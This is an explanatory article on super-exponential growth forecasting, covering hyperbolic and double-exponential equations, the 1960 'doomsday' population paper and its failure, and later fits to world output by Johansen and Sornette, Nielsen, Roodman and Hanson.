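# Super-exponential and accelerating-returns extrapolations of technological progress

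## What does it mean to grow faster than exponentially?

Super-exponential extrapolation is a way of forecasting a quantity whose percentage growth rate has risen as the quantity has grown. The quantity might be world population, the value of everything the world produces in a year or the computing power that a dollar buys. The forecaster fits a curve with the same property to a long record of the quantity, then extends it. Curves of one common type go to infinity at a definite date. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, recalls the best-known case, in which the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960 and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026. Later authors have done the same with economic output, stock indices and lists of historical turning points. How reliable such a date is depends partly on the data and partly on the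 mathematics of the curve.

### The growth equation

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. If y is the size of something and t is time in years, then

dy/dt = s·y

where dy/dt is the amount added per year and s is the growth rate. At 1% a year (s = 0.01) a doubling takes 69 years, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The members of an exponentially growing population need have nothing to do with one another: put together two isolated towns that each grow at 1%, and the total also grows at 1%.

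Now let the growth rate depend on size. The equation that most of this literature uses, here in the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B, where the exponent B is the scale effect. When B = 0, the growth rate does not depend on size and growth is exponential. When B is above 0, the growth rate rises with size and growth is hyperbolic. With B = 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate, so if a population were split into two isolated halves, each would grow at half the rate of the whole.

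To solve the equation, divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate from the starting size y0. The result is

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − s·B·t

The right-hand side shrinks by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero, and it does so at

t_c = 1/(s·B·y0^B)

When y^(−B) reaches zero, y becomes infinite. The date when this happens, t_c, is the finite-time singularity. In terms of the time remaining, the curve is y = (s·B·(t_c − t))^(−1/B). The initial growth rate is s·y0^B, so t_c equals 1/(B × initial growth rate).

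With y0 = 1, s = 0.01 and B = 1, the curve is y = 1/(1 − 0.01t). It starts out growing at 1% a year, like the exponential, but it doubles by year 50, again by year 75, and again by years 87.5 and 93.75, and it becomes infinite at year 100. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century.

Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, build a similar process by hand. A population of two grows at 2% a year, and the rate jumps to 4% when the population has doubled, to 8% at the next doubling, and so on. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the next 17.33, then 8.66, and the infinite sum comes to 69.3 years. They compare this to Zeno's paradox of the arrow, which has to cover half the remaining distance again and again and still arrives. (In the smooth equation the rate also rises within each doubling, so the date comes sooner, at year 50.)

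A smaller scale effect postpones the singularity without removing it. In the worked example, lowering B to 0.55, Roodman's estimate for gross world product, moves the date from year 100 to about year 182. With B = 0.1 the date is year 1,000, and with B = 0.01 it is year 10,000. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, works through this limit, in which the singularity recedes as the exponent 1 + B approaches 1 and vanishes only when the exponent is exactly 1.

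A hyperbola looks unremarkable for most of its course. An exponential that matches the worked example at the start, when both equal 1, and at year 99, when both equal 100, is well ahead in between. At year 50 the exponential has reached about 10 and the hyperbola only 2. At year 90 the exponential is at about 66 and the hyperbola at 10, so nearly all of the hyperbola's rise comes in the last nine years.

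### Acceleration without a singularity, and growth with a ceiling

Growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity on any date. In the equation above, y does reach infinity on some date, but only because of the equation's form. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general test. The time needed for a small rise in y is the size of the rise divided by the speed of growth at that level. There is a singularity if and only if these times, added up all the way to infinite y, have a finite sum.

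The double exponential, a curve whose logarithm grows exponentially, has no singularity. One version, adapted from Moravec, is dy/dt = 0.01·y·(1 + ln y), where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from y = 1, it also grows at 1% a year at first. Its first four doublings take about 53, 34, 25 and 20 years, and later ones keep getting shorter. The hundredth still takes about a year and the thousandth about a tenth of a year. The doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so the curve eventually passes every level but is finite on every date. Moravec also found that a small change to the equation, squaring the logarithm, is enough to produce a singularity.

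Ord warns that super-exponential growth does not by itself imply a singularity. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is super-exponential, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the quantity never becomes infinite. Someone who knew only the power-law equation would wrongly infer a singularity.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, goes the other way. Its equation is

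dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

where K is the ceiling. While y is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential at the rate r. As y rises the bracket shrinks. Growth in absolute terms is fastest at half the ceiling, and it fades to nothing as y approaches K. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of the sheep that settlers brought to Tasmania around 1800, which multiplied freely until they ran up against the available food.

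The table compares curves that all start at 1 and grow at about 1% a year at first. The logistic curve has r = 0.01 and a ceiling of 100.

| Shape | Year 50 | Year 99 | Year 180 | Year 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.64 | 2.65 | 5.8 | 17 |
| Exponential | 1.65 | 2.69 | 6.0 | 20 |
| Double exponential | 1.91 | 5.4 | 156 | 194 million |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 1.79 | 4.2 | 4,329 | past t_c |
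| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 2.00 | 100 | past t_c | past t_c |

A curve's early speed is a poor guide to what kind of curve it is. The logistic and the exponential are almost the same for a century, although only the logistic has a ceiling. At year 99 the double exponential is ahead of the hyperbola with B = 0.55, even though only the hyperbola has a singularity.

### Three graphs for telling the shapes apart

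On a graph with linear axes, accelerating curves tend to look alike, nearly flat for a long stretch and then steep. Forecasters therefore replot the data so that the shape they are looking for becomes a straight line.

The simplest way to replot the data is as the logarithm of y against time. Equal vertical distances then represent equal multiples, and the slope is the growth rate. An exponential is a straight line, super-exponential growth bends upwards, and a logistic flattens towards the horizontal. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, plot two thousand years of population and world output this way and point to the upward bend. The bend rules out a single exponential, but it can't distinguish a hyperbola from a double exponential, since both bend upwards.

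A second graph is made for the hyperbola. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

log y = constant − (1/B)·log(t_c − t)

so the logarithm of y plotted against the logarithm of the time remaining is a straight line, whatever the value of B, and the slope reveals B. Roodman's version for world output places 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 at equal distances along the bottom. Each tenfold cut in the remaining time multiplies y by 10 if B = 1, and by about 66 if B = 0.55.

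Anyone drawing the graph has to choose t_c first, because each data point's horizontal position is its distance from t_c. A wrong choice bends the line. In the worked example, the true singularity is at year 100. If someone assumes year 120 instead, the slope between successive doublings rises from 1.3 to 1.6 to 2.1, when it should stay at 1. With perfect data, one could try dates until the bend disappeared. Johansen and Sornette had few, noisy data points and found that many combinations of date and exponent fitted almost equally well, so they fixed the date by hand at several values and drew the graph for each.

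Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, objects to extending any straight line on a logarithmic time axis, and accepts doing so only on a linear one. The extension is mathematically valid for a true hyperbola with a known singularity date, t_c. But the line can only approach the date the forecaster put in, so the plot is no evidence for that date.

Plotting the reciprocal, 1/y, against time avoids the problem. For a hyperbola with B = 1, the reciprocal is a falling straight line (1 − 0.01t in the worked example) that reaches zero at t_c, so the reader can find the date by extending the line with a ruler. The reciprocal of an exponential falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, uses this graph to argue that a hyperbola has no moment of take-off, because no point on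 the straight line marks a change of pace, and that the sharp corner on the ordinary graph comes from the scale of the axes.

The reciprocal plot is straight only for B = 1. For any other value, one has to plot y^(−B), which means choosing B first. The reciprocal plot also squeezes the largest values together at the bottom. Levels of 50 and 100 sit at heights of 0.02 and 0.01 on an axis that starts at 1, which makes it hard to see a recent departure from the curve, the feature that matters most to a forecaster.

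### What the infinity means

No population or economy can be infinite, so an equation with a finite-time singularity must stop describing its subject at some point before t_c. In the worked example, the growth rate is always one divided by the time remaining. It is 10% a year with ten years to go, 100% a year with one year to go, and 1% an hour with a hundred hours to go. According to Roodman, one assumption that has to fail is that every advance spreads through the whole economy at once. The calculus relies on this assumption, which may be close enough at 1% a year but perhaps not at 1% an hour.

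So t_c is an outer limit. Sornette and Cauwels expect the real change to come slightly before it, but the equation doesn't determine how much earlier. That depends on the level at which something stops growth. In the worked example, the curve holds until year 90 if growth stops at a level of 10, and until year 99.9 if it stops at 1,000. This is why Ord thinks a hyperbola could be a useful model over a short time and still cover a very large range of growth.

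The equation also can't be used to predict what happens at the singularity. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of a drop forming on a tap. The drop's neck shrinks faster as it gets thinner, and the mathematical singularity corresponds to a real and abrupt event, the drop falling. Johansen and Sornette say that singularities in general "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Ord gives an example in which the infinity results from the choice of measure. A machine's average running time between mistakes goes to infinity when the machine becomes perfectly reliable, but its success rate only rises to 100%.

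Some economists treat a singularity as sufficient reason to reject a model. Robert Solow, who built the standard theory of steady growth, accepted that a quantity might eventually pass any bound, but objected to a model in which "it will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, replies that no simple model has to hold for all time, and that physicists keep theories of gravity that also contain singularities. He adds that exponential growth eventually fails too, because the volume of space that anyone can reach grows only as the cube of time. Sandberg seems right that the infinity alone is little reason to reject a model. It shows that the equation will fail by a particular date, but an exponential equation will also fail at some point.

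"The singularity", as a name for a future technological transition, is distinct from the mathematical term. The name goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg lists nine later meanings, including an explosion of machine intelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and accelerating change in general. He also lists progress that literally becomes infinite, but notes that few if any people believe in it. Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the term, uses it as a metaphor based on the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and says it does not involve infinity. He expects a technological singularity from ordinary exponential growth, while a researcher can fit a curve with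 a finite-time singularity to population data without holding any view about machines.

### Fits and mechanisms

A forecaster can extend a curve on two different grounds. A phenomenological fit is a curve chosen because it matches the data, with no tested account of what produces its shape. A mechanism-based extrapolation is a projection from a model of causes whose parts can be checked separately from the curve. Roodman illustrates the difference with forecasts of the coronavirus epidemic in 2020. One prominent American model was a phenomenological fit. It took the hump-shaped course of the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy, matched its early part to the American figures and used the rest as the forecast. A mechanism-based forecast would start from how quickly the virus passes from person to person, which researchers can measure without using the national curve.

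## What did the 1960 doomsday equation claim, and what happened to it?

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) produced the doomsday equation in *Doomsday* by fitting a curve to old estimates of world population, and they also offered a reason why population should grow in this way. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The article appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960. According to its subtitle, population would approach infinity on the doomsday date "if it grows as it has grown" over the past two thousand years.

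### Why more people might mean faster growth

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" begins with a population in "paradise," with unlimited food and no hazards. Each member adds to the total at a constant rate, called productivity, which is fertility minus mortality, so the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually then assume that productivity falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. If productivity falls linearly as the population grows, the result is the logistic curve. The paper accepts that this curve describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

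People may be different, they argue, because people communicate. Animals that can't communicate well are like players in a game with many sides, where one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. Players who can communicate form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts as a single player whose only opponent is nature, and each new member can make the coalition more versatile and effective. As evidence the authors mention the long build-up of human societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. They therefore let productivity, a, rise with the number of people, N:

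a = a0·N^(1/k)

Here a0 and k are constants that they estimate from the data. This is the general hyperbolic growth equation with a scale effect of B = 1/k, and its solution is

N = K/(t_0 − t)^k

where K is another constant and t_0 is the date of the singularity, which the authors name "doomsday".

The coalition argument gives a reason to expect productivity to rise with population, but it doesn't determine how fast. If productivity rose with the logarithm of the population, the curve would be a double exponential, with no doomsday. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot chose the power law "tentatively", and they measured neither communication nor its effect on births and deaths. They also introduced productivity as a "weak function" of population, but with the value of k they later found, productivity doubles whenever the population doubles. The singularity therefore comes from the choice of formula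 and the fit, and the mechanism adds little support for it.

### The fit

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, or about a hundred generations. They took them from encyclopaedias, almanacs, League of Nations and United Nations publications and a few scholarly works, and they dropped any that seemed merely to copy another. They then used least squares, a method that chooses the constants to make the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The results were

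t_0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years

K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11

k = 0.990 ± 0.009

A typical estimate lay about 7% from the curve, measured by root mean square deviation. A k of 0.990 corresponds to a scale effect of 1.01, which makes the curve almost exactly the simplest hyperbola. On that curve, world population was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday.

The choice of a Friday the thirteenth was partly showmanship, although the decimal .87 does point to the middle of November. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which carries a long extract from a *Science* news report, the New York Times explained in 1960 that von Foerster had looked for a suitable date near the centre of the range and found one. It was also his birthday. "It was a joke," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in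 *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, pointing to the margin of five and a half years either way. That margin, which runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032, assumes the shape of the curve and covers only the scatter around it. *End of the world in 2026?* gives a date near 2100, with k at 1.17, as another reasonable fit.

The authors also give a formula for the doubling time, their Equation 8. For a doubling it reads

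doubling time = (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (t_0 − t)

With k = 0.99 the bracket comes to 0.503, close to the one half of a hyperbola with B = 1. Equation 13 should be the same formula with the numbers filled in, but it has 0.445, which would need a k of about 1.18, far outside the stated error. The fitted curve, which stands at 2.79 billion in 1960, confirms 0.503. That factor puts the next doubling 33.7 years later, when the curve does reach 5.58 billion. A factor of 0.445 puts it 29.8 years later, when the curve has risen by only 79%. The printed constant is probably a slip, and it doesn't affect the doomsday date, which comes directly from the fit.

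### The claim about Charlemagne

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday if they had applied the equation to the evidence about world population available in their time. It estimated that Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of the date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, and it put the margin in 1960 at about ten years.

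This is a weaker test than a hindcast, which would fit the curve to estimates up to 1800, say, and compare the result with the populations of 1850, 1900 and 1950. Von Foerster and colleagues report no such comparison. They measure the early predictions against 2026.87, the date they got by fitting the same curve to all the data. Since no doomsday had happened, they could not check whether a prediction from Charlemagne's time was right.

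The roughly stable doomsday date means that the earlier and later population estimates lie near one hyperbola. If population had been growing exponentially, each later ruler would have calculated a later doomsday, because a hyperbola fitted to a constant growth rate always puts the singularity the same distance ahead. But the errors are large relative to the time that was left, at about a quarter of it for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and about a seventh for Napoleon. Charlemagne also had no figures for world population, so his "evidence" consists of estimates that scholars made many centuries later. And von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had seen the whole record when they chose the formula he supposedly used.

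They argued that their extrapolation was modest because doomsday lay only 4% beyond their last observation. The 4% figure is about right in calendar time. But on their curve, the population doubles fewer than five times in the 1,958 years of data and infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

Running the curve backwards also gave odd results. It implied 200,000 people a million years ago and a lone "Adam" 200 billion years ago, although the authors cited an estimate that the universe was only 24 billion years old. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. They had fewer doubts about the near future. Technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, and they concluded "with considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least three more. In their best-known line, they predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be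 "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

### The critics

*Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), a set of letters about the article, filled much of eleven pages of *Science* on 24 March 1961, and von Foerster and his co-authors answered in the same issue. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote in June and also got a reply. The historian MacEachern, who has worked through von Foerster's papers, found in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster took one of the letters to be hostile and sent the journal a withering rebuttal. He then learned that the letter was a joke and had to rewrite his answer in a hurry.

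The dispute was partly about method. Demographers projected population from fertility and mortality and expected it to behave stably. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an equation directly to total population, included communication as a cause of growth, and concluded that population was unstable.

One objection was that population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This is true but barely weakens the equation, because the doubling time falls below nine months only in 2025, when the curve has already passed 100 billion. Birth rates become a problem sooner. By 2017 the equation requires growth of 10% a year, which even with no deaths would take one birth a year for every ten people alive, including men, children and the old. The squeezing comes later still, as the curve reaches one person per square metre about eleven hours before doomsday, using the land area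 given in the article.

In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn declined to discuss the article at length because others had already dealt with it, but he predicted that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Von Foerster and his co-authors replied that April in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" (listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*). In demography, a projection is a calculation of what follows from certain assumptions, and a forecast is a statement about what will happen. The article's subtitle is worded as a projection, with an "if", but its sentence about Charlemagne is worded as a forecast, with the claim that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

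### World population since 1960

Dorn turned out to be wrong about the record. The table compares the 1960 curve with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | 1960 curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For three decades the actual population was larger than the curve predicted. In 1975 James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" Also in the 1970s, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner called the 1960 article "very good" and again calculated 2026, this time from the 1972 population. His calculation was only partly independent of the original fit, because he took its growth constant from a chart of the historical record. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and the table supports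 his claim.

The historian MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation was relatively accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. The figures support this, except that in 1974 the actual population was about 14% above the curve, twice the typical error of the original fit. The curve and the actual population were closest in the mid-1990s, when they crossed and then diverged.

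The equation fails even when the error margin on its date is taken into account. Moving doomsday to the end of the margin, in 2032, and keeping the other constants the same still gives about 15 billion people for 2020. This overestimate is better evidence against the curve than an uneventful 13 November, because the margin extends more than five years past that date.

Growth rates show the failure much earlier than totals do. Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) reports that world population passed two billion in 1930, three in 1960, four in 1974, five in 1987 and seven in 2011. From these dates and the 2024 figure, we can calculate the average annual growth rate for each period and compare it with the rate the curve required. On a hyperbola with B = 1, the time remaining until doomsday is one divided by the growth rate. The last column adds this to the midpoint of each period.

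| Period | Growth on the 1960 curve | Actual growth | Singularity date implied by actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1960 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2019 |
| 1960–1974 | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2016 |
| 1974–1987 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2039 |
| 1987–2011 | 3.8% | 1.4% | 2070 |
| 2011–2024 | 13% | 1.2% | 2100 |

Up to the early 1970s, the population grew faster than the equation required, and doomsday seemed to be getting closer. But Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the article appeared. Between 1974 and 1987, the growth rate was already below what the equation required, while Umpleby could still correctly report that the population was ahead of schedule. The lead from the earlier years hid the slowdown until the mid-1990s. Someone watching the growth rate could have seen by about 1980 that the acceleration had stopped,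 at least fifteen years before someone watching only the total.

Since then, the implied date of the singularity has moved later by more than a year each year. Demographers now expect population growth to end. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the probability of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. According to the press release, carried by Scoop as *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The 1960 equation predicted that it would pass that level in 2009.

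The 1960 paper's assumption about technology has held up better than its population curve. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) credits von Foerster with correctly assuming that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. However, technology has had to feed about 8 billion people, not the 26 billion that the curve projected for 2020.

### Was it meant as a forecast?

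*Science* returned to the article in October 2026, with a news report and a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". In the extract on Slashdot, Birchenall calls the failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The mid-twentieth century was exceptional at least in that, as Gibbs recounts, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates quickly in many countries while birth rates stayed high. Falling mortality can speed up growth only until there are few early deaths left to prevent. An equation for total population can't account for this limit because it has no separate terms for births and deaths.

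Cohen explains the failure by saying that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", which is what they did. This is true of the equation but less fair to the article, whose last section is about holding the birth rate down. That section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would keep population at a chosen level as a thermostat does with temperature. It would have required cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value, or the average family to slightly more than two children.

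Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, bases a defence on that section. Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the article with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek and says von Foerster never believed in a doomsday in 2026. According to Rocha, he wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that adapts, and that humanity should curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

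There is good evidence for much of this. The article contains obvious jokes, including a closing remark that emigrants to space would unfortunately get no re-entry permit, and it explicitly calls for population control. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, which appeared within weeks of the article, already reported that von Foerster did not really expect infinitely many people and was using the equation to get attention for birth control, so this reading was not invented later to excuse a failed prediction.

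The text gives less support to Rocha's other point, that the article was a lesson in the failure of extrapolation. Von Foerster and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. Because deviations from the curve stayed small over two thousand years and several technological revolutions, they are confident that the pattern will continue unless people deliberately stop it. They also report error margins, which shrink from one historical ruler to the next. MacEachern adds that von Foerster "never broke character" when he answered critics. Rocha relies partly on conversations that took place long after 1960, and by then von Foerster may have seen the article in light of his later work on self-organising systems.

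Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot probably meant the date as a joke and the curve seriously. They did not expect an infinite population, but they did claim that growth would keep accelerating unless humanity introduced some form of control. Growth stopped accelerating within about a decade, although no worldwide control mechanism ever existed.

The article is also vague about what control would involve. It lists legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children among other people's suggestions, and TIME reported that von Foerster considered such taxes comparatively painless. MacEachern found a different emphasis in von Foerster's correspondence. When a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him in November 1960 that the problem would soon be under control if women could decide how many children to have, von Foerster answered that he agreed with everything she said. According to Shendruk,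 the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, about the cut the article had called for.

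## Does the history of world output follow a hyperbola?

The failure of the 1960 population curve doesn't show that a hyperbola also fails for gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, because economic growth need not slow when births fall. Roodman prefers output to population because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. But for most of history the two series contain nearly the same information. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of early output are largely estimates of population multiplied by a roughly constant income per person. The two series diverge only in the last two centuries, the period most of the disagreement is about.

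### A common date and a missing take-off

Johansen and Sornette concluded that population and output were heading for the same singularity, in 2052 give or take ten years. The date comes mainly from the population data. A plain power law fitted to two thousand years of population figures put the singularity in 2078. They then added a wave whose cycles shorten by a constant ratio as the singularity approaches, a pattern they had earlier reported in breaking materials and before stock market crashes. This cut the typical error by about three quarters, and the best fit gave 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, most of them with a few of the earliest or latest points removed. Seven versions gave dates near 2052, but the eighth, which had no data after 1970, differed markedly.

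Johansen and Sornette's economic evidence for 2052 is an extended Dow Jones index going back to 1790. A more elaborate formula gave 2053, after they had discarded most of the candidate fits because the parameters looked implausible. They did not derive a date from world output. They plotted it against assumed singularities in 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found the match satisfactory each time, so the output figures are compatible with 2052 but don't single it out. They also fitted the power law to the logarithm of output, to reduce the effect of inflation, so their curve for output itself is much steeper than a hyperbola.

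Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They argued that friction and finite size smooth out any real singularity, so they took the peak as a sign that humanity was already entering the transition. This makes their claim hard to test, since both continued acceleration and a slowdown would support it.

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, fitted the simplest hyperbola, with B = 1, to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Nielsen finds that 1/GWP follows a straight line from the year 1000 to about 1955. Extending the line gives a singularity in 1972, but after about 1955 growth fell below the hyperbola and became roughly exponential. Nielsen disputes the economist Oded Galor's Unified Growth Theory, in which a long stagnation ends in a sudden take-off, around the time of the Industrial Revolution in the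 developed regions. Nielsen argues that there was no take-off and that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth.

The plot can't support such a strong claim. Maddison's world totals cover only five dates between 1000 and 1820, and the plot hides recent departures from the curve. Nielsen's curve gives an output of about $1.98 trillion for 1913, in 1990 dollars. Roodman's series, which builds on the same estimates, has $2.77 trillion, or 40% more. On the reciprocal plot, this gap is less than 2% of the line's height in the year 1000. Readers therefore miss that output grew by 2.1% a year from 1870 to 1913, while the curve grew by 1.3%.

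Nielsen's regional results are also hard to reconcile with a single world hyperbola. The singularity falls in 1897 for the former Soviet Union, 1929 for Western Europe and 2040 for Asia, while Africa and Latin America need two hyperbolas each. Hyperbolas with different singularities don't add up to another hyperbola, and their sum would have gone to infinity in 1897. World output could stay on its hyperbola until 1955 only because one region after another had left its own curve.

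### Why shocks matter more in hyperbolic growth

Both studies fit a curve directly to the historical record and treat shocks as departures from that curve. Roodman argues that this is inadequate for hyperbolic growth, because a shock that changes the size of the economy also changes how fast it grows afterwards.

The earlier worked example, y = 1/(1 − 0.01t), shows how large the effect can be. Without shocks, y reaches 2 in year 50 and infinity in year 100. If a plague halves y in year 50, it falls back to 1, its growth rate drops to 1% a year, and the singularity moves to year 150. If a lucky invention instead doubles y to 4, its growth rate also doubles, and the singularity moves to year 75. By year 74, the lucky economy has reached 100, the undisturbed one 3.8 and the unlucky one 1.3. If growth had been exponential, the three would have stayed in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1.

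Roodman builds such shocks into the growth equation:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here Y is GWP, s·Y^(1+B) is the hyperbolic term, and the constant δ is a steady rate of gain or loss. dW is a random step, drawn afresh at every instant, and σ sets the size of these steps. Each step changes Y and therefore the growth rate that follows. A single set of parameters can then describe many possible histories, including some in which the wheel is invented a thousand years earlier or not at all.

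The equation gives a probability distribution for output at any later date. Roodman looks for the parameters that make the recorded sequence most probable, taking each output estimate as the starting point for the next. The method can handle very uneven gaps, which matters because the first two output estimates are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. On simulated histories with a known B, its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for the regression method that Michael Kremer used for population in 1993.

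Roodman chose the form of the random term partly because it allows an exact solution already known from finance. But B then governs both the growth and the randomness, so the fit may misjudge how random history was. The equation allows outcomes other than an explosion, since the estimate of B can be zero or negative, and a small economy can shrink to nothing if δ is negative. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

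### What the fit gives

The preferred series for world output runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The scale effect B is estimated at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so the growth rate doubles whenever output grows about 3.5-fold. In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, and the probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69.

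That probability holds only if the equation continues to hold, so we can infer very little about the real world from it. The 95% margin of 16 years either side of 2047 also depends on the model being right, as did the margin on the 1960 date. The choice of data matters too, as Roodman's four versions show.

| Data used | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
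| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman only mildly prefers the last version. It excludes the period before language, when innovations probably spread very differently, and yearly fluctuations, which could make the long-run scale effect look too small. These reasons are sensible, but using yearly figures would move the date by 26 years, more than the stated margin.

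The median explosion year depends less on errors in the ancient figures than on recent data. When Roodman raised or lowered the whole series, changing the oldest figures most, the median stayed between 2043 and 2050. With the series cut off in 2000, the median is 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years. The date implied by population growth has similarly moved later.

Roodman also tested the model against exponential growth and decisively rejected the exponential. But the exponential he tested assumes one constant growth tendency over twelve thousand years, which hardly anyone defends. The test doesn't rule out exponential growth at a series of different rates, or an acceleration that has ended.

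### How well it matches history

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE and compared them with the historical record. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. The equation can therefore reproduce the broad course of growth, including a very long slow phase and a late surge. The match is weaker evidence that the equation can predict growth, because Roodman fitted its parameters to the same record.

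In a second check, which is closer to a hindcast, Roodman fitted the model only to data from before each date and simulated the step to that date. Output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the simulations that start in 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years already include the earlier surge. All four figures since 1990 are at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, with no link between one and the next.

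Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. His analysis is better evidence on the Industrial Revolution than Nielsen's straight line, because it compares the departure with the variation expected from earlier history. Three very high values in a row are harder to attribute to chance than a single result at the 95th percentile.

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. He presents the model as an "outside view", a forecast from the long-run record that should challenge the usual expectation of world growth at 2.5% a year or less. If the old pattern continues, he thinks some kind of economic explosion will follow, most plausibly through artificial intelligence. More generally, he concludes that the human system is unstable and could go up or down. In one of his simulations, a growing economy uses up natural resources faster than they renew. Output takes off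 as before, but then resources plunge and output falls to zero.

This reading is more defensible than the date, but the statistics support only the tendency to explode, which is part of the fitted equation. The collapse comes from a separate simulation, for which Roodman assumed a rate of resource depletion rather than estimating it from history.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The same long record can also look like a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson (1998) models it this way in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, using 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Hanson assumes that several exponential processes were present from the start, and that the fastest began so small that it took longest to become visible.

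Hanson's simplest version adds up four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error is 1.8%, while the best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10% and goes to infinity in 2004. The exponentials fit better, but they also have more adjustable parameters. The 58-year term has no obvious historical meaning, and Hanson suspects it only smooths the change from farming to industry.

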